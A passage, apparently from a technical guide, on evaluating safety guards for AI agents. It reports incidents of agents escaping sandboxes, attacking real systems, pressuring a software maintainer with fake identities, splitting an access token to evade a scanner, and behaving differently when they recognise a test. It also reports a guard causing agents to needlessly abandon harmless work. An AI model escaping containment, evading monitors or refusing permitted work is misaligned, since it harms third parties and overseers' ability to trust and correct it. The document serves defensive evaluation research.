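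Neither Anthropic nor the first two organisations it reached had noticed the activity, although the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts. Its first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a further set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic (2026) later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Keeping logs was not enough, because in most cases nobody was reading them during the runs.

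In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' written statements that they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. After further tests, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In either case, only a sentence in a prompt had separated the agents from the internet.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the first three incidents. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. New monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier.

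Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations and now asks outside testers to follow stricter rules. By default, a sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model, and the keys for that connection should be stored outside the sandbox. Testers should confirm this setup before every evaluation and run a live monitor that can stop the evaluation. Prompts should contain instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than claims about the environment that may be false.

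Outsiders have less information about Irregular's side of the failure. A critic quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record said of the company's account that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular says that it has no active issues, that its audit is still under way and that it will publish a paper on the security of evaluations.

EDRM (2026), an organisation that works on electronic evidence, adds Meta and Moonshot AI to the developers whose models acted outside their permitted scope in tests disclosed that summer. It argues that the four cases should not be treated as repeats of the same escape, because containment failed in different ways.

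### AISI: internet access left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a third kind of failure, in which the isolation worked as designed but the design allowed harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

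In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The agent did this without escaping from a sandbox. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the 19 actions had limited effects.

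Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which is about 21% of the 43 runs with that model. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way in new tests, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. As with Artifactory, the agents were separated from the tester's systems but not from one another.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitor built for this evaluation and noticed the behaviour on 28 July through general security monitoring. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions outside the task. Testers will also have to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

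### Checking the isolation before a run

Several of these failures would have been easy to find beforehand. A request from one of Irregular's machines to an outside website would have shown that the machine was online. Before starting an unsafe agent, a tester can run an ordinary program that tries harmless versions of the actions the sandbox should block.

| Layer | Harmless probe | Expected result |
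|---|---|---|
| Compute | Try to read a marker file on the host machine | The file is out of reach |
| Files | Write an empty file outside the permitted folder | The write fails |
| Network | Request a page from the tester's own outside server, both directly and through each permitted service | The server receives nothing |
| Credentials | List the accounts that the agent could use | Only test accounts appear |
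| Other runs | Leave a note in one run and look for it in another | The note is absent |
| Logging | Look up the attempts above | A log outside the sandbox contains all of them |

A failed request might only mean that the test server was down, so the tester should also run the probe with the connection deliberately open to confirm that it can succeed. The probes need to run after the sandbox has started, in the same software image and on the same kind of machine as the agent. The tester should repeat them before each run because, as GitLab's fallback shows, the sandbox may fail to start even if it passed an earlier check. If any probe gives the wrong result, the agent should not start.

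Simple probes only cover paths the tester has thought of. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses too. The model first reads the configuration, then tries to escape under close supervision, and is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. This means running the potentially unsafe agent before the tester knows the sandbox is secure, so Anthropic recommends doing it without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is adding automated probes that repeat such checks regularly, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

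Passing these checks does not prove that a sandbox is secure. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident, but the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. The tester still needs live monitoring and a quick way to end every run. Keeping anything valuable out of the agents' reach also limits what a failure in one layer can expose.

### What stricter isolation costs

Closing off the internet can make a task impossible, which may change how the agent behaves. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using files that were online. After trying for a long time, it tried to break through Artifactory. In the hacking evaluation behind the July incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

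A guard tested on such tasks may face more attempts to get around restrictions than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic and AISI now both call for checking that each task can be solved within the rules. This should reduce the problem but won't eliminate it. A faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others went outside the task even though they had the instructions they needed.

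Isolation can also remove the dangers that a guard is supposed to handle. An agent with no network connection cannot leak a document, so the absence of leaks in a test would not show whether the guard works. An agent may also behave differently if it notices that the environment is artificial.

Testers can recover some realism by putting substitutes inside the sandbox. Copies of software packages and saved web pages let an agent install tools and look things up, although a saved page cannot respond to anything the agent sends. To test a guard on an agent that emails strangers, a tester can set up a mail server with made-up recipients. The emails reach no real people, but a program or language model has to write the replies, so the later part of the run depends on a guess about how people would answer.

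## Do agents behave in a test as they do in use?

A live test in a sandbox measures how much harm a guard prevents there. The result applies to real use only if the agent attempts the same things in both. The agent may recognise the test and act differently. The test may also be too short or too simple to trigger the behaviour the guard should stop.

### How each problem biases the result

In the invented example from earlier, harm in real use falls from 40 to 12 cases per 1,000 tasks. Suppose a developer tries to measure this drop in a sandbox.

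| Situation | Harm without guard | Harm with guard | Cases prevented | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 40 | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| Agent recognises half of the runs as tests and does no harm in them | 20 | 6 | 14 | 70% |
| Agent decides that nothing is real and does half as much harm again | 60 | 18 | 42 | 70% |
| A refusal gives the test away, so only the guarded agent behaves better | 40 | 6 | 34 | 85% |
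| Test is too short for half of the harms | 20 | 1 | 19 | 95% |

If the agent behaves well because it recognises the test, the guard seems to prevent half as many harms as it would in use. The agent also looks safer than it is, with or without the guard. The relative reduction stays at 70% only because the example assumes that recognition is unrelated to how hard a harm is to detect. If a refusal reveals the test to the agent, the test overstates the guard's effect, because it attributes the agent's caution to the guard.

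Suppose that 20 of the 40 harms take one obvious step and the other 20 take hours of repeated attempts. The guard prevents 19 of the quick harms and 9 of the slow ones. A short test produces only quick harms, so the guard appears to prevent 19 of 20, but 11 of the 12 harms that remain in real use are slow ones that the test never produced. A short test can also underrate a guard that reviews whole traces, because its value may appear only in long runs.

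### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An agent that recognised every test but behaved no differently would not bias a guard's score.

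The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while doing the task. Testers can instead search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any recognition the agent does not write down. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also look for a signal there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied internally distinguish evaluation from real use, though such a signal need not affect what a model does.

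In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Newer models make such remarks more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's results for Astra. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Given this high awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

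Anthropic's newest figures are based on the model's internal state. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading that state reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

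This is closer to what someone testing a guard needs than a count of remarks, because it concerns the agent's choices. But the judge infers the connection, and the score doesn't show the size or direction of the change. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost no estimate of either.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. It also said it suspected a test more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement may still be real, since Opus 5.5 had a similarly low rate (3.3%) and a lower test-awareness score.

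### Saying it and acting on it

An agent's remarks about being tested don't reliably show whether the test changed its behaviour. It can write "this looks like a test" and carry on as it would have anyway, or behave differently without mentioning the test. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to change the agent's awareness of being tested, or its remarks about it, while keeping the task the same.

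*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, or deleted them. They found that this had a limited effect on the models' behaviour.

A model can still behave differently in a test after its remarks about the test are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write type hints (optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use, as a harmless stand-in for behaviour that a tester would care about. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The main model still wrote type hints more often in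 tests, by 7.0 percentage points, and a smaller model did so by 65.3 points. Because training created the habit, this shows that behaviour can change without a detectable mention of a test, but not that it often does.

A test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) applies more directly to ordinary models. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. It took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment that offered one. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

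If a guard's test contained a cue like that, the guard would have about 7 shortcuts to prevent in every 100 runs instead of 34. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well. The 34% also comes from a test, so the rate in real use could differ from both figures.

An agent that recognises a test doesn't always behave more safely in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of a test shifted their safety-related behaviour in different directions for different models. AISI's simulated hacking challenges, which OpenAI's system card describes, may overstate the danger Astra poses. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet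 access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are simulated, it would do less harm in real use than in the test. AISI has not established whether this is the case, and Anthropic's models have attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

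Even an experiment that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested can be ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. This could mean that the model is less safe in real use than in tests, or that suspicion of a test is part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

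For a steering guard, the most important thing to test is what the agent does just after a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting runs at the point where its guard, Auto-review, had denied an action. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra never tried to get around the denial. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. OpenAI also checks for "oversight gaming", in which an agent's reasoning about grading or monitoring leads it to act in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A second model checks the agent's written reasoning for this, so it can miss cases where the agent writes nothing about it, and it cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

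### Failures that take hours

A test can miss a danger even when the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested, as the model in OpenAI's July 2026 report shows. When it met an obstacle during limited internal use, the model kept trying where earlier models had stopped.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results there. A test with a 30-minute limit would have ended before the escape.

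In another case, a scanner detected an access token (a kind of password for software) and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. If a test had ended at the first block, the scanner would have appeared to succeed.

An agent is more likely to get around a guard in a longer run, even if it becomes no more determined over time. A 2% chance in each hour adds up to about 38% over 24 hours.

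After pausing access to the model, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests. It says that improving on these tests "led to safer behavior once deployed in production", but gives no figures to support this, such as the number of tests, the scores before and after, or the rate of unwanted actions in use. It reports only that it observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

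Even if the model did behave better, the tests may not have been the cause, because OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, added a monitor that could pause sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI does not explain how it would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

### Tests built from real transcripts

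A tester can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by starting it from real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations from an earlier model's use and remove identifying details. They then have the new model replace one of the old model's responses in each conversation, given only the conversation up to that point. The rate of unwanted behaviour in the new responses is their forecast for the new model in use, which they can check against real traffic after release.

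According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI's method correctly predicted the direction of changes in error rates 92% of the time. That is useful for comparing models, but a forecast that gets the direction right can still misestimate the error rate.

Agents are harder to replay because they need tools. To test Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

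The agents still sometimes recognised the replay. Astra showed in its output that it was aware of a test in 9.6% of its runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. OpenAI gives more weight to a separate check in which a model saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it could not distinguish them.

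When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness does not explain its lead. A change in how Astra reasons might explain some of the lead, because the monitor relied on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

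OpenAI compares one model with another. To test a guard, a developer could instead replay the same tasks twice with one model, once with the guard and once without. The agent would still inherit a history produced by another model and take over only for the final turn, so the test could miss problems that build up over several turns. The method also needs private transcripts, although Williams and colleagues found that public chat data remained informative. It cannot detect rare harms. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary, puts the limit at one case in 200,000 messages.

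### Environments closer to real use

A tester who builds an environment from scratch can try to remove signs that it is a test, but adding more detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. For the invoice agent, hundreds of convincing supplier records might not help if no company would give it the task. Awareness also disappeared in that study when the researchers removed instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking.

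Realistic tests, which run long tasks on real software, take more computing time and more work to set up. A sandbox also becomes harder to isolate the closer it comes to a company's real systems, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Researchers can also change the agent instead of the environment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints mainly in tests. When they adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did in real use. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and it could affect other behaviour too.

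An easier precaution is to repeat some runs while telling the agent explicitly that they are a test, as peralice did. If the harm rate changes a lot, the tester should not expect the guard's measured effect to carry over to real use. An unchanged rate is only weak evidence that the effect will carry over, because the agent may have recognised the test in both versions.

### Running a guard that only logs

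A developer can avoid an artificial environment by attaching the guard to an agent that already does real work and switching off the guard's interventions. The guard judges each action before it runs and logs a verdict, but the action goes ahead either way. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The agent has no test to recognise and receives no refusals or feedback, so it behaves as it would without the guard.

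Like other recordings of unguarded runs, the resulting logs can be used to score a guard that only stops the agent, but for a guard that steers the agent they show only how often it would have intervened.

The main drawback of log-only running is that it does not prevent the harm it flags. If the monitor correctly flags a €9,000 payment to a fraudster, the payment still goes through. Log-only running is therefore suitable only for an agent that the developer would be willing to run without the new guard, or one that has other protection. A developer can keep an old guard active while a new version logs, but the new version is then tested on an agent whose behaviour the old guard has already changed.

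Someone also has to check the guard's verdicts. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading every flagged action, but misses are much harder to find. Suppose the guard judges 10,000 actions and flags 50, of which reviewers find 10 unsafe. They then check a random 1,000 of the 9,950 unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. Even so, about 0.3% of the unflagged actions, or roughly 30, could be unsafe. The guard may have missed nothing, or 30 of 40 unsafe actions, which is a miss rate of 75%.

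## What does running the same tasks with and without the guard show?

Researchers run the same tasks in a sandbox with the guard's interventions on and off, then compare how the runs end. Unlike log-only running, this shows what an agent does after a refusal. The paired runs measure the guard's whole effect on the agent, including the useful work it prevents.

### How to set up paired runs

For the invoice agent, a tester could proceed as follows:

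1. Choose the tasks, including ordinary invoices as well as fraudulent ones, and write down which final states count as harm and which as success.
2. Restore the database to its starting state, run the agent on a task without the guard, and score the result.
3. Restore the same state and run the same task with the guard.
4. Repeat both several times, in random order.
5. For each task, subtract the harm rate without the guard from the harm rate with it, then average these differences over all tasks. Do the same for useful work.

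If 4 of 5 unguarded runs of a task end in a payment to a fraudster, and 1 of 5 guarded runs does, the guard's effect on that task is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Extra repeats make this figure more precise but provide no information about other tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats an experiment with five tasks and three repeats as five paired observations rather than fifteen.

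Results can vary widely between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of several coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

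Running the same tasks with and without the guard reduces noise from the choice of tasks, because a hard task is hard either way. Repeating each task reduces noise from the model's sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two kinds of noise. A tester can check how much noise remains by comparing two sets of unguarded runs, much like the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If those two sets differ as much as the guarded and unguarded runs do, the test has not detected an effect.

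Checking only the final state can miss harm that happened along the way. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) studied simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. In a common simulator setting, the robots made contact with an obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of the runs that reached the goal.

### What to hold fixed

The runs with and without the guard should use the same model version, sampling settings, instructions, tools, permissions and starting files. If the agent's standing instructions mention the guard in only one set of runs, the comparison measures the combined effect of the guard and the mention. That is acceptable only if the developer would also mention the guard in real use.

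The guarded and unguarded runs also need the same computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same model solved 6 percentage points more tasks with unlimited memory and processing power than under the strictest limits. If a guard runs in the agent's container and uses some of its memory, more of the guarded runs may crash, and those failures could be mistaken for an effect of the guard's decisions. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. Running all the unguarded tasks in the morning and all the guarded ones in the afternoon could therefore distort the comparison.

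A refused action may use up one of the agent's steps, so the tester should decide in advance whether retries count towards the step limit. If they count, the guard can make the agent run out of steps, and if they don't, the guarded agent gets extra attempts. The most informative rule is the one that will apply in real use. The tester should also keep crashed and unfinished runs in the comparison, since the guard may affect which runs finish.

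The result of even a fair comparison can depend on a setting that both conditions share. Pham and colleagues tested a guard that stops a robot from stepping into obstacles and turns it towards a clear path. When the simulator stopped robots at obstacles, the guard raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five agents. When the simulator let robots slide along obstacles, the guard did not change the success rate, although more of the successes were free of collisions.

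### When the guard's messages lengthen the context

A steering guard adds text to what the agent reads, and the extra length can affect the agent regardless of what the text says. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer input can lower a model's performance even without distracting content. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that some agents' performance declined severely at 100,000 tokens, and that how often they refused harmful tasks changed unpredictably.

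A single refusal is too short to matter in this way, but a guard that adds 500 tokens after each of 200 actions would add 100,000. If the agent's software cuts older text to make room, the user's instructions could also disappear sooner.

Extra steps may reduce agents' success more than extra text does. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents succeeded less often as tasks required more dependent steps. Padding the context lowered success but did not steepen this decline, whereas shortening the context did. A guard that forces many retries could therefore reduce useful work more than one that writes long explanations.

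The tester should keep these effects in the main comparison, because the agent would read the same messages in real use. To find out whether the content of the messages matters, the tester can add a third condition in which the agent receives neutral text of the same length at the same points.

### AgentGuard: less misbehaviour, more abandoned work

*AgentGuard* uses paired runs to test 15 rules for a coding agent. The rules come from 461 recorded runs in which agents misbehaved, for example by weakening a failing test instead of fixing the bug. AgentGuard loads the relevant rules into the agent's context before the agent acts. It cannot block anything, so it is a weaker guard than most of those discussed so far.

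The test used 100 new tasks. Each combined several ordinary steps with one problematic step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Every run started in a fresh container with the same files, tools and permissions. Three people reviewed all 600 traces.

| Outcome | Without rules (300 runs) | With rules (300 runs) |
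|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal behaviour | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) |
| Problematic step handled correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) |
| All feasible harmless work completed | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| Harmless work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| Everything done correctly | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

"Abnormal behaviour" includes going beyond the task, damaging the project and claiming results without evidence. It dropped by much too large an amount to be chance, but the drop in completed harmless work could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3.

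The reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each guarded run. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81.

| Category | Effect of the rules | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Prevented abnormal behaviour, no harmless work lost | 100 | 33.3% |
| Beneficial | Prevented abnormal behaviour, some harmless work lost | 29 | 9.7% |
| Neutral | No effect | 139 | 46.3% |
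| Adverse | Some harmless work lost | 25 | 8.3% |
| Adverse | Introduced abnormal behaviour | 6 | 2.0% |
| Adverse | Introduced abnormal behaviour and lost harmless work | 1 | 0.3% |

Harmless work was lost in 55 runs (29 + 25 + 1), while new abnormal behaviour appeared in only 7. The main problem was that the agent often stopped more work than necessary when it reached the problematic step. An invoice agent with this fault that found one suspicious invoice in a batch of ten would leave the other nine unpaid. It would have handled the danger correctly, but a person would have to finish the job. Less harmless work would be lost if the agent refused only the unsafe step and continued with the rest.

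Judgements about single runs are less certain than the totals because runs vary by chance. If the rules did nothing, chance would produce about as many apparent gains as losses. The reviewers found 129 safety gains and 7 losses, a net gain of 122 runs, which is close to the drop of 127 in the outcome counts. Chance therefore cannot explain most of the safety gains.

The 55 runs with lost work are harder to interpret because the number of runs that completed all their harmless work fell by only 21. The rules may have helped the agent finish its work in other runs, an effect the reviewers' categories did not cover, or some of the 55 runs might have left work unfinished even without the rules.

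The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, because the rules appeared in the traces. Their high agreement does not rule out a bias that all three shared. Since every task included a problematic step, the test does not show how much the rules would interfere with ordinary tasks.

### Six guards on the same household robot

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guards on an embodied agent (one that controls a body), here a simulated household robot. They gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions, such as starting a fire, and disguised the unsafe ones with five kinds of jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what it would normally refuse.

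Two of their measures separate the guard's interventions from the harm itself:

bypass rate = attacked runs in which the guard never intervened ÷ all attacked runs

hazard success rate = attacked runs in which the intended harm occurred ÷ all attacked runs

The two can differ because an attack may fail even without a guard. When GPT-4o planned the robot's actions with no guard, fewer than half of the attacks caused harm. The table gives averages over the five kinds of attack, for guards that read only text. The last column compares the time taken on safe tasks with and without a guard.

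| Guard | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | About 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.1% | 19.7% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | About 1 |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22.1% | 13.4% | 2.7 |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.1% | 23.9% | 2.8 |
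| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 1.0 |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.5 |

RoboSafe barely distinguished attacked runs from safe ones. It intervened in 92.8% of the attacked runs and 91.0% of the safe ones, so it looks best only when the safe tasks are left out. The robot completed 64.8% of safe tasks without a guard and 11.3% with RoboSafe. Stopping 92.8% of runs at random, before the robot moved, would have lowered the hazard success rate to about 3.5%, compared with 5.8% for RoboSafe.

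AgentSpec prevented the least harm, but it interrupted only 3.4% of safe tasks, and the robot completed 63.8%. EMBGuard was in between when it checked plans. It interrupted 31.1% of safe tasks, and the robot completed 45.8%.

The time figures can make a guard that blocks too much look better than it is, because a blocked run ends early. RoboSafe was still slow, because its own checks took about 23 seconds per safe task, compared with less than a second for Llama Guard and EMBGuard.

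The gap between detection and prevented harm is clearest for RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan and asks for a new one if it finds a violation. It intervened in 18% of attacked runs, yet harm fell by 23.9 percentage points. Even if every intervention had prevented a harm, about 6 points of that drop would have come from runs with no recorded intervention. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard intervened in 7.3% of attacked runs and harm fell by 18.2 points.

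Wang and colleagues credit the new plans with steering the robot away from harm. But asking for a new plan is an intervention, so it should not explain a drop in harm in runs where the guard never intervened. The bypass rate may count some replanned runs as bypassed, or attaching RoboGuard may have changed the robot's behaviour in another way. Reporting harm separately for runs with and without an intervention would help settle this.

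AgentSpec intervened in 19.5% of attacked runs, but harm fell by only 12.2 percentage points. The other interventions probably came too late or stopped runs that would have been harmless.

### The cost in useful work depends on the tasks

How much a guard reduces an agent's useful work can depend on the tasks. In one test in *StepGuard*, the guard cut the success rate of attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, while the agent's useful work rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentHarm, a different test set, the same guard lowered task completion from 70.9% to 52.8%, and another guard, ShieldAgent, lowered it to 18.7%. A developer should therefore measure lost work on tasks like those the agent will do.

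Some guards do not appear to reduce task completion. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that agents completed 70.2% of tasks without a guard and between 70.8% and 71.3% with one. However, the share of unsafe actions fell only from 10.6% to 7.1%, so the guards may have changed too few runs for a drop in completion to show.

The quality of a guard's feedback matters too. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that although ToolSafe gives feedback, it often stopped attacks at the expense of the user's original task. The paper's own guard did better by telling the agent how to revise a compromised plan.

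### Governor: which runs trigger a warning?

Developers can also compare guarded and unguarded runs in real use, where the tasks differ between runs. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) makes this comparison for Governor, a guard meant to prevent failures and wasted effort rather than harm to others. Governor labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When the sequence matches a rule, such as 12 exploring steps in a row, Governor adds a short warning to the agent's context.

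| Runs | Number | Succeeded | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Governor | 101 | 88.1% | 22.2 |
| With Governor, all runs | 246 | 94.3% | 14.0 |
| With Governor, at least one warning | 193 | 96.4% | 16.3 |
| With Governor, no warning | 53 | 86.8% | 5.6 |

Runs with a warning succeeded more often than runs without one, but this is weak evidence that the warnings helped. An agent can be warned about taking 12 exploring steps only if its run lasts at least 12 steps. Deng acknowledges that runs that fail early end up in the group without warnings. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias, because patients must survive long enough to receive a treatment.

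A useless rule can look effective if we compare the runs it affected with the rest. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail within five steps, and the other 90 reach step 12, after which 3 fail. If a rule adds a blank message at step 12, 96.7% of the runs it affects will succeed, and none of the others will.

The bias matters because Governor uses such comparisons to tune itself. After every 50 runs, it uses a chi-square test to compare the success rates of runs with and without each rule's warning. If the warning seems to help, Governor tightens the rule. A useless rule that only applies to long runs could therefore become stricter over time.

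Governor also looks up how similar runs without a warning ended. But a rule fires whenever its condition holds, so comparable runs without a warning can only come from before the rule was active or from when its threshold was different.

Comparing all runs before and after Governor avoids this bias because it includes the early failures in both periods. Deng also kept the agent's instructions unchanged. But the tasks may have changed, and the user may have learned to make better requests. The difference between 12 failures in 101 runs before Governor and 14 in 246 after could also be due to chance. Governor's chi-square test gives about 3.1 for these numbers, below its 3.84 threshold for changing a rule.

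Deng suggests randomly assigning each new task to run with or without Governor. In the unguarded runs, Governor could stay in log-only mode and record when it would have given a warning. The developer could then compare runs that received a warning with runs that would have received one. Governor has no influence on either group until the first warning, so runs in both would have had to last equally long to be included. Applying the current rules to the 101 older traces would be an easier version of this check, but it would not correct for changes in the tasks over time.

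## How can the effect of a single intervention be measured?

Governor's warnings were hard to evaluate because a run has to last a while before it can trigger one, which biases comparisons between runs with and without warnings. Counterfactual replay removes that bias by comparing continuations of the same run from the same moment. The tester restores a recorded run to the point where the guard intervened, then lets the agent continue several times with the intervention and several times without it. This measures the effect of one intervention, rather than the guard's effect over whole tasks, which paired runs measure.

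### How a replay works

In the earlier invoice example, the agent noted without asking anyone that a supplier had changed banks (step 3), then paid the new account (step 4). Suppose a guard replaces step 3 with a question to the manager. To measure the effect, the tester restores the database, the files and the agent's conversation to their state after step 2, and checks that the restoration worked. The tester then sends the question instead of making the note, shows the agent the reply, and lets the same model continue with the same settings until the run ends. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the tester repeats this from the same restored state, perhaps five times.

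If four of the five continuations end safely, the guard may not be the reason, because the agent might have noticed the problem by itself before paying. The tester therefore also runs a placebo replay, which restores the same state, executes the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. If three of five placebo continuations end safely, the intervention raised the share of safe endings from 60% to 80%, an effect of 20 percentage points.

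The placebo matters less when the flagged action is itself the harm. If the guard had stopped the payment at step 4, every placebo run would send the money.

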